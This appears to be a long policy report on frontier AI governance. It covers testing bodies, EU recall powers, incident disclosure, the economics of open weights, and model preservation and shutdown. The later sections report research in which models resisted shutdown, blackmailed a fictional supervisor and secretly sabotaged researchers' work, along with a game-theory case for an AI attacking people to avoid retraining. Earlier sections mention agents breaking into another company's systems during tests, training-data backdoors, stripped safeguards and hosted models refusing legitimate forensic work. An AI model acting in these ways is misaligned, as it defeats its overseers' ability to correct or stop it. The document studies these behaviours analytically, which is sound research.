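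Earlier voluntary promises had mixed results. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained commitments from companies to security testing and information sharing. A year later, MIT Technology Review found progress on testing and cybersecurity but more to do on public reporting. Shortly before Trump took office, FedScoop asked 16 signatories for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep their promises, and only some explicitly said they would. Some companies changed their practices, though they might have done so anyway. The accord has no penalty, but its text allows its steps to be turned into law later, which would add one.

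### A testing centre close to the White House

A government laboratory could check developers without depending on them for income. The United States has one in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of CAISSI's parent institute now runs the center as acting director.

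In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems no longer appeared.

The argument for the change is that a centre the president's staff listen to may get more money, and its warnings may reach someone who can act on them. A stronger centre could also have checked the warning that led to the June order against Fable 5. But informal reporting leaves no clear record of who asked for what. If the White House wanted a finding softened, the public might never know there had been another version.

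Trump's choice of officials adds to the concern, because his Super Intelligence Force includes Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. A critical report on Claude from a centre that Michael could influence would be hard to trust, and so would a favourable report on a company that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Nobody has shown that officials altered any finding, but outsiders can no longer read the centre's reports and so have no way to tell, which already makes the centre less useful.

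CAISI would gain more credibility by publishing its methods and results than by moving to another department. Other laboratories could then repeat the tests, and any change made to the methods or results under pressure would be easy to see. A fixed term for the director would also help, as would a rule that the centre send Congress the same report it sends the White House.

### Who can order a model off the market

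Of the five texts, only the EU AI Act lets a public authority order changes to a model. It imposes its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

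The European Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can then request that the developer comply with the act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, 500 times the highest fine in New York.

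These powers give the Commission bargaining strength over a company that wants European customers, but they are less useful in an emergency. The Commission may have to gather documents, run an evaluation and talk to the developer before it acts, whereas Anthropic took Fable 5 down 90 minutes after the American order. A withdrawal also applies only in the EU. The developer keeps the weights and can go on using them internally and selling access elsewhere.

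It is also unclear how well the act covers accidents before release. It excludes testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. An evaluation is hard to classify under this rule if the developer meant to keep it in a sealed environment but its agents reached another company's computers.

American proposals for a power to stop models are at an earlier stage. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that California published recommendations on 18 November that include continuing oversight and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Until such proposals become law, American officials who want to act on an alarming incident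 report will have to look for authority in other statutes, as the Commerce Department did in June.

### What more disclosure would cost

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. A description of how a company protects its weights helps a thief, and so does an early report of an unfixed flaw. State offices that collect such reports from every large developer will become targets, perhaps easier ones than the companies. The Illinois General Assembly addresses part of this problem by allowing developers to restrict auditors' notes and require them to work on site.

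A rival planning sabotage would want different facts, especially where the clusters are and how far automated research has come. None of the three state acts requires developers to publish where their clusters are. But Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, the automated AI research that rival states have most reason to fear. A confidential report to Washington would not reassure Beijing, while a public one could reassure or alarm it, depending on the report's contents.

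More paperwork may also fail to change how companies behave. A company can publish a long framework, send a summary every quarter and still train its next model as it would have anyway. The legal duty to follow the framework makes this less likely, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

Despite these costs, outside information can lead to earlier corrections. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had recognised that its own agents were responsible, and after the incidents OpenAI began asking for a stricter law. One company's experience cannot show how often that happens, and OpenAI might have traced the agents without the announcement. Outside information is also useful beyond any single incident. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main purpose of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and policymakers understand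 how large the risks are.

Most of the costs depend on who receives the information and when, so a law does not have to choose between secrecy and immediate publication. Applied to the summer's incidents, a rule assembled from existing laws and proposals could work as follows:

1. The developer monitors models during training and testing, as OpenAI proposes, and reports any break-in to another organisation's systems. It also reports any theft of weights, whether or not anyone gets hurt.
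2. The deadline is New York's 72 hours from a reasonable belief, counting from what the staff knew and not from the end of an internal inquiry.
3. The full report goes to the regulator, and a shorter warning goes to the victim and the victim's government. Australia would have heard from OpenAI by 3 September at the latest.
4. An auditor that the government licenses, but does not direct, gets the agents' complete records and gives the regulator an unredacted report.
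5. The regulator can suspend the activity that caused the incident for a few days, and needs a court's approval to extend the suspension.
6. The public gets a dated account once the developer has fixed the flaw, or after a fixed period if it has not.

The power to suspend is the part most open to abuse, so it should cover as little as possible. After the Hugging Face attack, a regulator could have stopped OpenAI's cyber evaluations without taking any model away from customers. Such an order would still work only if OpenAI carried it out and the regulator recognised the danger in time.

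## Open weights: what follows when no one can recall a model

A regulator can suspend a model only if somebody controls every copy of it. OpenAI could have stopped its own hacking tests in July 2026, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in 90 minutes. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody controls all the copies.

### What the developer gives up and what others gain

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can still do after release if it hosts the model itself. A developer that publishes the weights loses these powers over every downloaded copy.

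| Power | While the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | It can log requests and look for abuse | It sees nothing of what happens on other people's machines |
| Revoking access | It can close an account | Anyone with a copy can keep using it and pass it on |
| Updating safeguards | It can change them for all users at once | Users decide whether to install a new version, and attackers won't |
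| Withdrawing the model | It can end the service | It can only take down its own download page |

Removing a published model's safeguards is cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than 200 dollars' worth of computing. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model reveals little about the versions other people make from it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, its staff trained the model to perform malicious tasks and found it not substantially more dangerous than existing models, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* This test is better than examining only the original, but it covers only the modifications that OpenAI's staff thought of. Since the release, other people have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards.

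Closed models can lose their safeguards too. Researchers have removed one model's safeguards through the developer's own fine-tuning service, but a developer can notice such misuse and cut off the user's access.

Open weights give outsiders some of the control that the developer loses. Researchers can audit an open model without anyone's permission, whereas METR needed records from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Customers can adapt the model, decide when to change versions and keep their data on their own servers. If the developer stores the data instead, a court can order it to hand the data over. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes a court order in January that made OpenAI give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it.

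A local copy also keeps working if a foreign government cuts off access. The June order against Fable 5 made this a real concern. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned about a United States that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

Local control also helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack. Its staff first tried frontier models through commercial interfaces, but the models refused to analyse evidence that contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model running on their own machines, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. This is one company's account of one incident, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such work.

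However, a model can be hard to understand even for someone who has its weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites research showing that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. It reports no public evidence that a state has done this to a Chinese model. Outside testers do find some faults. The security company CrowdStrike knew which topics to try, so in 2025 it could show that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned topics such as Tibet.

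### A lag of months

Open models trail closed ones, and the lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open one that performs as well. Estimates differ because they measure different things:

- Epoch AI, a research group, compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. It put the average lag at about three months, according to Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. Mozilla's estimate from September 2026 was just over four.
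- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.
- The US Commerce Department's testing centre judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May. In July it found GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

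The AISI estimate is the most relevant to misuse, but it has gaps. The 2025 range comes from internal tests without a public breakdown by model, and the longer tests cover only a handful of simulated networks. AISI also estimated that one long run on such a network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. An actual attacker would have other expenses, but the price of the model would hardly be an obstacle.

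A short lag limits what a cautious developer can achieve alone. Suppose a developer finds that its new model is alarmingly good at breaking into banks' computer systems, so it withholds the weights. If a rival publishes an equally capable model five months later, the first developer has given the banks five months. That may help a lot, but only if they use the time to repair their software.

These estimates could understate what withholding achieves, because they compare open models with closed ones that the public could already use. Some trailing developers seem to train their models on the outputs of leading ones. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, rivals would find it harder to catch up with a model they could not query.

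### Who is delayed?

The lag is an average over models, but withholding delays some people more than others. A foreign intelligence service may steal the weights or buy access through a middleman, while a small hospital's security staff would do neither. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically.

Commey considers three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute if the developer withholds its model, but opportunistic attackers mostly cannot, so they depend on easy public access. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who protect software. The developer has four options: keep control of access, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish with safeguards, or publish with almost none. Commey adds up the benefits and harms of each option over time, giving less weight to later ones.

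The condition for publishing is easiest to see in the simplest version, which compares publication with permanent control. Let *H* be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Let *λ* be the rate at which they find substitutes, so that their average wait is 1/*λ* years, and let *ρ* be the yearly discount rate. Withholding prevents only the harm they would have done while waiting, which is a share *ρ* ÷ (*λ* + *ρ*) of the total. Let *G* be the net value of everything else that changes on publication. It includes the benefits to users and the gain in defence, minus opportunistic misuse and the loss from never being able to recall the model. Rearranging Commey's result, publication is better when

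*G* > *H* × *ρ* ÷ (*λ* + *ρ*).

Commey's illustrative values are *ρ* = 0.35 and *λ* = 0.95, so adversaries need just over a year on average to find a substitute. If *H* is 100, withholding prevents harm worth 27, and publication is better if *G* is above 27. The harm prevented would fall to 13 if adversaries needed only five months, and rise to the full 100 if they could never find a substitute. When *G* is negative, for instance because publication would create many new criminals, withholding is better however fast the adversaries are.

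The result depends heavily on the discount rate. If the rate is 0.05 instead of 0.35 and the wait is still one year, withholding prevents only 5 percent of the adversaries' harm, because a year's delay matters little over such a long horizon. Commey does not vary the rate in the sensitivity tests.

With the same values, an adversary has a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year, and a defender has a 50 percent chance. Publishing the model therefore adds slightly more expected capability to the defender than to the adversary at that point, even though Commey assumes the model is a little more useful for attack. But opportunistic attackers, who had almost no access before, gain nearly all of the model's capability.

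Commey then compares all four options in a more elaborate version, in which a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. Giving defenders a head start of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Publishing with safeguards is close behind at −1.112, followed by control at −1.459 and publishing with almost no safeguards at −1.955. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

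A head start helps only if defenders use it in time. At the assumed rates, there is about a 72 percent chance that defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. If adversaries needed five months on average to find one, no head start could raise that chance above 51 percent.

All the values in this baseline are assumptions. Commey collected some measurements but left them out of the calculation because none measures a quantity the model requires.

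| Input | Assumed value | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries' average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | AISI's lag of four to seven months between releases, which is not the time an adversary needs |
| Defenders' average wait | 1.43 years | None |
| Time selected defenders need to put protection in place | 0.4 years on average | None |
| Opportunistic misuse that removable safeguards deter | 62 percent | None |
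| Defensive work lost to safeguards on open models | 13 percent | None; the refusals at Hugging Face came from hosted models |
| One-time loss because nobody can recall the weights | 0.38 with safeguards, 0.52 without | None |

The last row probably explains much of the disagreement about open weights. Someone who thinks a published model could help kill millions of people will put in a far larger number than 0.38, and the calculation will then favour control.

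Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, control in 18 percent and publishing with almost no safeguards in 7 percent. These figures are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions. Control was best in 8 percent of cases when Commey narrowed the range and in 32 percent when Commey widened it. Commey's model shows what a developer would have to measure before claiming that secrecy gains time, but it cannot settle whether a particular developer should publish.

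### What remains within reach

Hosting services are the easiest place to regain some control. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so many customers will rent access from a company that has them. That host can keep logs, add safeguards and close accounts, much as the developer could before publication. A government could require every host in its territory to do this. But a customer turned away by one host can try another abroad, and a spy agency would use its own machines. Websites that distribute models could also remove versions without safeguards, which would make those versions harder for casual users to find.

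Chips limit the use of the largest models. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill 18 chips of 80 gigabytes each, before counting working memory. But the larger gpt-oss model runs on one such chip, and DeepSeek published six smaller models along with R1. Laptops due this autumn can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. Chip controls therefore constrain an attacker who wants thousands of agents at once much more than one who needs a single copy of a smaller model.

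The publisher also still controls its next model, which gives it considerable influence over anyone who has built on the last one. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped to fund, is based on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither publisher can take back the model it released. But an open model that is four months behind the frontier at release will be 16 months behind a year later if nothing replaces it.

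### Three proposals for deciding what gets published

Tiered release would make publication depend on how dangerous a model is. The Centre for Future Generations wants risk assessment and demonstrated safety to determine how open a model may be. Toh and Jain would allow open weights for simple models used in teaching, require registration for more capable research models, and keep the weights of frontier models private. Evaluators would assess a model's capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record, and its tier would depend on whichever of these was most worrying. Toh and Jain want an independent body to decide, because developers now judge their own releases.

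The strongest objection, which follows from Commey's analysis, is that a tier based on what a model can do ignores whether attackers can already get an equivalent. If a model has a free foreign substitute, keeping it private would mostly deprive defenders, so it may call for a different decision than an equally capable model with no substitute. An evaluator could take substitutes into account, but would then have to approve dangerous models simply because somebody else had published an equivalent. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

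Export controls would apply when technology crosses a border. The US rule on model weights, which the Trump administration rescinded in 2025, had exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the benefits of allowing their publication "currently outweigh the risks". China is now considering stricter controls. Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote in August, in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, that they expected China to release basic models freely, review frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones within the country.

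The draft export controls that China's Commerce Ministry published on 16 October cover 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), they would restrict models trained on "important data" that have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* adds a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and treats the technical thresholds and the data test as separate criteria, a reading under which the controls would cover more models. Technology already in the public domain would stay exempt, and exports of open-source AI could get automatic licences. Open releases could therefore continue, but Beijing would have a chance to refuse one. Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules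 and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model.

An export control on weights can work only before publication, by preventing the model from being open. Just Security objects that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse. Khawam recommends controls elsewhere in the supply chain, which avoid this problem but have other gaps. American chip controls may slow the training of China's next model, but they cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained. Limits on who may use hosted American models could make distillation harder. However, Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* relays a report that OpenAI and Google legally supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba,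 Baidu and Tencent.

The Manhattan Institute would encourage more publication instead. American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return for that protection, the institute would have them publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Customers could then plan around American models instead of Chinese ones. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American models.

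The difficulty is finding models that are both good enough to compete and safe enough to publish, a zone the institute itself calls narrow. If American companies published their models a year after launch, and Chinese open models stayed four to seven months behind the frontier, the American releases would trail the Chinese ones by five to eight months. To compete, the companies would have to publish within about half a year. Evaluators would then have a few months to make an irreversible decision, knowing that a refusal might deprive a company of its legal protection or leave the market to China. Evaluations under that pressure would need to be more independent than the company-paid audits that Illinois will require.

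### Bans and sovereignty

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that by July 2026 both the US and Chinese governments had signalled that they might restrict open models. Some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Technology companies responded with a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which admits that developers cannot control released weights but argues that attackers will have advanced AI anyway and defenders need it too. Anthropic, which some people had accused of wanting a ban to protect its business, replied that it had never advocated one. It called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, though there is a lot of room for disagreement about which models are dangerous.

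People who oppose banning open models can still disagree about whether those models should face the same checks as closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that they should, because publishing a model does not make it less risky. This seems right, and if anything the review should be stricter for open models, since their developers cannot correct a mistake after release.

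*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on Chinese models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Whether a ban is practical depends on what it covers. A government can stop its own agencies from buying products built on Chinese models, and it can order cloud companies in its territory to stop hosting the models. Finding out what every private company runs on its own servers would be much harder, especially since companies modify and rename models. People learned what Rakuten's model was built on only by inspecting its configuration files. Stopping downloads would be harder still. A ban would therefore mostly restrict companies that obey the law, while criminals and foreign intelligence services kept their copies.

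The threat to other countries' supply of models may now come from Beijing as much as from Washington. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their best models, and that one option was a ban on public release. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published after the October draft, describes signs of a shift in China's long support for open models and discusses the implications for sovereignty.

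The argument that open weights can give a country sovereignty still holds, in a narrower form. Hindustan Times' *Let's make China work for us, securely* argues that a Chinese model on Indian hardware can leave India more independent than an American model accessed through a foreign interface. The Chinese developer has no connection to the copy, gets no data from it and cannot switch it off. This would remain true of existing copies even if Beijing stopped all future releases.

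*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that countries could also become dependent on Chinese companies that give the weights away and sell the technology around them, as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. A country can avoid this by running the model on its own systems, but *Who controls intelligence?* (Daily Sabah, 2026), which favours open weights for Turkey, points out that this takes hardware and considerable in-house expertise. A ministry that downloads Kimi K3 today will still have it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it will need the 64 accelerators to run it and will probably have to buy them from a foreign company.

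## Persistence: who may end a model, and how models respond

A developer that has not published a model's weights can decide whether the model continues to exist. That decision affects customers who rely on it, researchers who want to study it, and possibly the model itself. People use the word "shutdown" for at least four events, and three of them are easy to undo.

| Event | What stops | What remains | How to undo it |
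|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a session | One running copy | The weights and all other sessions | Start again, with the old context if somebody saved it |
| Withdrawing a product | Access for some or all customers | The weights, perhaps still in use inside the company | Offer the product again |
| Storing the weights unused | Every running copy | A file | Load the file onto chips |
| Deleting the weights | Every running copy | Nothing, if no other copy exists | Impossible without another copy |

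OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers within days, which it could do because it still had the weights. It announced the second withdrawal in January 2026. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites that announcement as evidence that people can still switch off today's models whenever they want.

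Storing a model's weights preserves the model but may not preserve a particular agent. An agent that has worked on a project for months also depends on notes and context that are not in the weights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) therefore defines a reversible off-switch as one that saves both the weights and the system's current state.

### A promise to keep the weights

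Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) is the most detailed public policy on retired models. Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. The promise lasts at least for "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It does not cover experimental models that few people use, or guarantee that anyone outside the company can use preserved models.

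Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it, record any preferences about future models, and store the resulting report with the model's weights. It did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

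The company gave four reasons for the policy: some users value particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, models might have interests that matter morally, and some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. It called the reason about models' interests the most speculative.

Anthropic later went further for one model, Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to software developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its reflections during its interview, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review its essays and post them unedited. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, and it warned that a model's answers can depend on the interview's context and on whether the model trusts the company.

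Storing a model costs much less than offering it to the public. A trillion-parameter model can fit on a one-terabyte disk, while Anthropic says the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to the number served. In a personal blog post from May 2026, *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, Hong counted eight Claude retirements in the previous year. Eight more disks a year would not burden a company of Anthropic's size. Each disk is another copy that somebody could steal, but an offline disk in a vault is much easier to guard than a model that is serving customers.

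Other developers seem to have promised less. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's commitments went further than any he had seen from other AI companies. That is one observer's impression from a year ago. A developer may keep its old weights without promising to, because they are cheap to store and useful for research.

### Orders to destroy a model

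Governments have so far done more to make companies delete models than to make them keep models. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the political data firm Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had collected from consumers. The order also covered any algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from that data, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. This remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to stop a company from profiting from what it learned unlawfully.

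*America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) describes how the FTC used the remedy again in 2021 against Everalbum, over facial recognition, and in 2022 against Kurbo, over children's privacy. CyberScoop reported that two settlements with Amazon, one over its Ring security cameras, brought the total to five cases.

None of these cases involved a frontier model, and the remedy would be much harsher if one did. Developers train frontier models on huge amounts of text from many sources, and if one of those sources were unlawful, an order with the 2019 wording would cover the whole model. But the developer would have a reasonable defence. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, traced the agency's authority to its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation" (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). Destroying a model that millions of people use because of one small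 data set may not meet that standard. Several of the five cases ended in settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide how far this power goes.

An order to delete a model also has to reach every copy. For a model sold through Amazon Bedrock, the order would have to bind Amazon as well as the developer, and for a model with published weights it could not succeed.

### Who could enforce the promise

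It is hard to say who could sue if Anthropic broke its promise and deleted an old model. Customers might have a claim if their contracts mentioned preservation. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Shareholders have little reason to care about an obsolete model. The model has no standing in court because the law treats it as property, and Salib and Goldstein note that owners are free to destroy their software.

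The promise is also weakest in the situations where the weights are most at risk. Anthropic promised to keep them for as long as the company exists, so a bankruptcy that ended the company would also end the promise. The official in charge of the bankruptcy would probably sell the newest models, which would be valuable, but might see no reason to pay for storing old ones. If another company bought Anthropic, the buyer could argue that the original company no longer existed and that the promise had therefore ended. A valid court order to delete the weights would override both a private promise and a contract.

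Anthropic could strengthen the promise by giving an encrypted copy to an independent archive under a contract that bound future owners. Several trustees could share the key. The archive would need instructions for responding to a state order, because a government that wanted a capable old model might find the archive easier to pressure than the company.

### Experiments with replacement and shutdown

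In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as software agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, Claude 4 could infer from invented emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts that Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reports that in such tests Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, and misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option.

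Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved more when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was in a test. This makes it less likely that the model misbehaved only because it recognised a test. But Anthropic grouped the runs by what the model wrote, so some other difference between them could explain both the statement and the behaviour. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use.

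Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues measured something simpler. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. The researchers then varied the instructions:

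| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about allowing shutdown | 88–95% | 88–95% | 88–95% |
| Comply with shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | not given | not given | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | not given | not given | 2% |

When researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test on three leading models and told them exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the models were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them.

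The newest results are mixed. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they searched for new failures and found some. In one fictional project, researchers planned to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, and an AI agent working for them had objected. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. One model secretly interfered with the work in 11 runs, another did so once, and the other ten never did. Several models interfered without permission but did not hide it.

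*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a study of a prompting method, included a small replication of two of the 2025 scenarios and reports no harmful actions in 48 runs, with or without the method. Each combination of model, scenario and prompt had only three runs, and three runs without a harmful action are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 63 percent. Even the 48 runs together, if they all had the same underlying rate, would only rule out rates above about 6 percent. Developers may also have trained newer models on these well-known scenarios, and the study calls for harder and less public ones.

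### A wish to persist, a role or a misunderstanding

Writers who expect models to resist shutdown usually argue that an agent can achieve almost nothing once it is switched off, so staying on is useful for nearly any goal. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has made a version of this argument precise. He proved that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its off-button if it prefers the future it expects when left running, and will press the button itself if it prefers the future it expects after a shutdown.

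One of the six assumptions is that the agent cares only about results and is indifferent to tampering with the button. Developers could try to train a model that objects to the tampering itself. Thorstad adds that an agent can have several goals at once, and that respect for people's wishes may outweigh the usefulness of staying on. The theorem therefore shows which designs would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that developers will build them.

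Misunderstanding explains the results better than a strong wish to persist does, at least for most models in the mathematics test. Researchers had told the models to finish a task, and clear instructions to allow shutdown usually removed the resistance. A model trying to survive should have resisted more when it learned that a better system would replace it, but the models in DeepMind's test complied. Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain because it often resisted even after two explicit instructions. Thorstad points out that one model in a single study of a harmless task is weak evidence about catastrophes.

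Role-play explains the blackmail better. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic has suggested that models learn from science fiction, in which AI systems often rebel when people try to deactivate them, and repeat the pattern under pressure. The company changed its training data in response. In the test by Lynch and colleagues, the model that interfered most often also suspected a test most often, in 12 of 20 runs. But it interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so the suspicion made little visible difference.

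A model can cause real damage while playing a role or following confused instructions. In an emergency, the person ordering it to stop may have no time to word the order perfectly, and a safe system has to stop anyway. These experiments mainly concern stops that rely on the model's cooperation. A cloud host can stop a model by cutting the power, whether or not the model understands the request, as long as no copy is running elsewhere.

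Preserving a model's weights would also reassure it only if it was reacting to the prospect of deletion. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence especially when its replacement would not share its values. Storing the old model would not stop a replacement with different values from taking over its work. A cleaner experiment would keep the task and instructions the same and randomly vary whether the model was told that its developer would pause it, store it, delete it or replace it with a system with different goals. If only the replacement's goals changed the model's behaviour, promises to preserve weights would have little effect on safety.

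### Why each side might attack first

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider future systems much more capable than today's. Their game applies to an AI that has goals its owner does not share, can plan strategically, and has some chance, but no certainty, of defeating people. The game applies whether or not the AI is conscious. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. People attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, and the AI attacks by permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

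| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

The AI and people face a prisoner's dilemma. If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have got 3,000 each from peace.

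The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the order of the payoffs follows from assumptions about law and technology. Salib and Goldstein assume that striking first gives an advantage. The owner has a lawful reason to replace an AI that pursues other goals, because a better-aligned one would earn more. The owner gains from replacing the AI but bears only part of the danger, since an AI that expected the police and army to enforce its replacement might act against everyone. If the AI is growing stronger, people have another reason to act early, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

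Threatening the AI with punishment would not help. A system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right to survive is not enough

The obvious remedy is a law against deleting AI systems or changing their goals. In the model, people could still make the AI work for them under such a law, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. The AI would get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. People would then get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so both sides avoid war.

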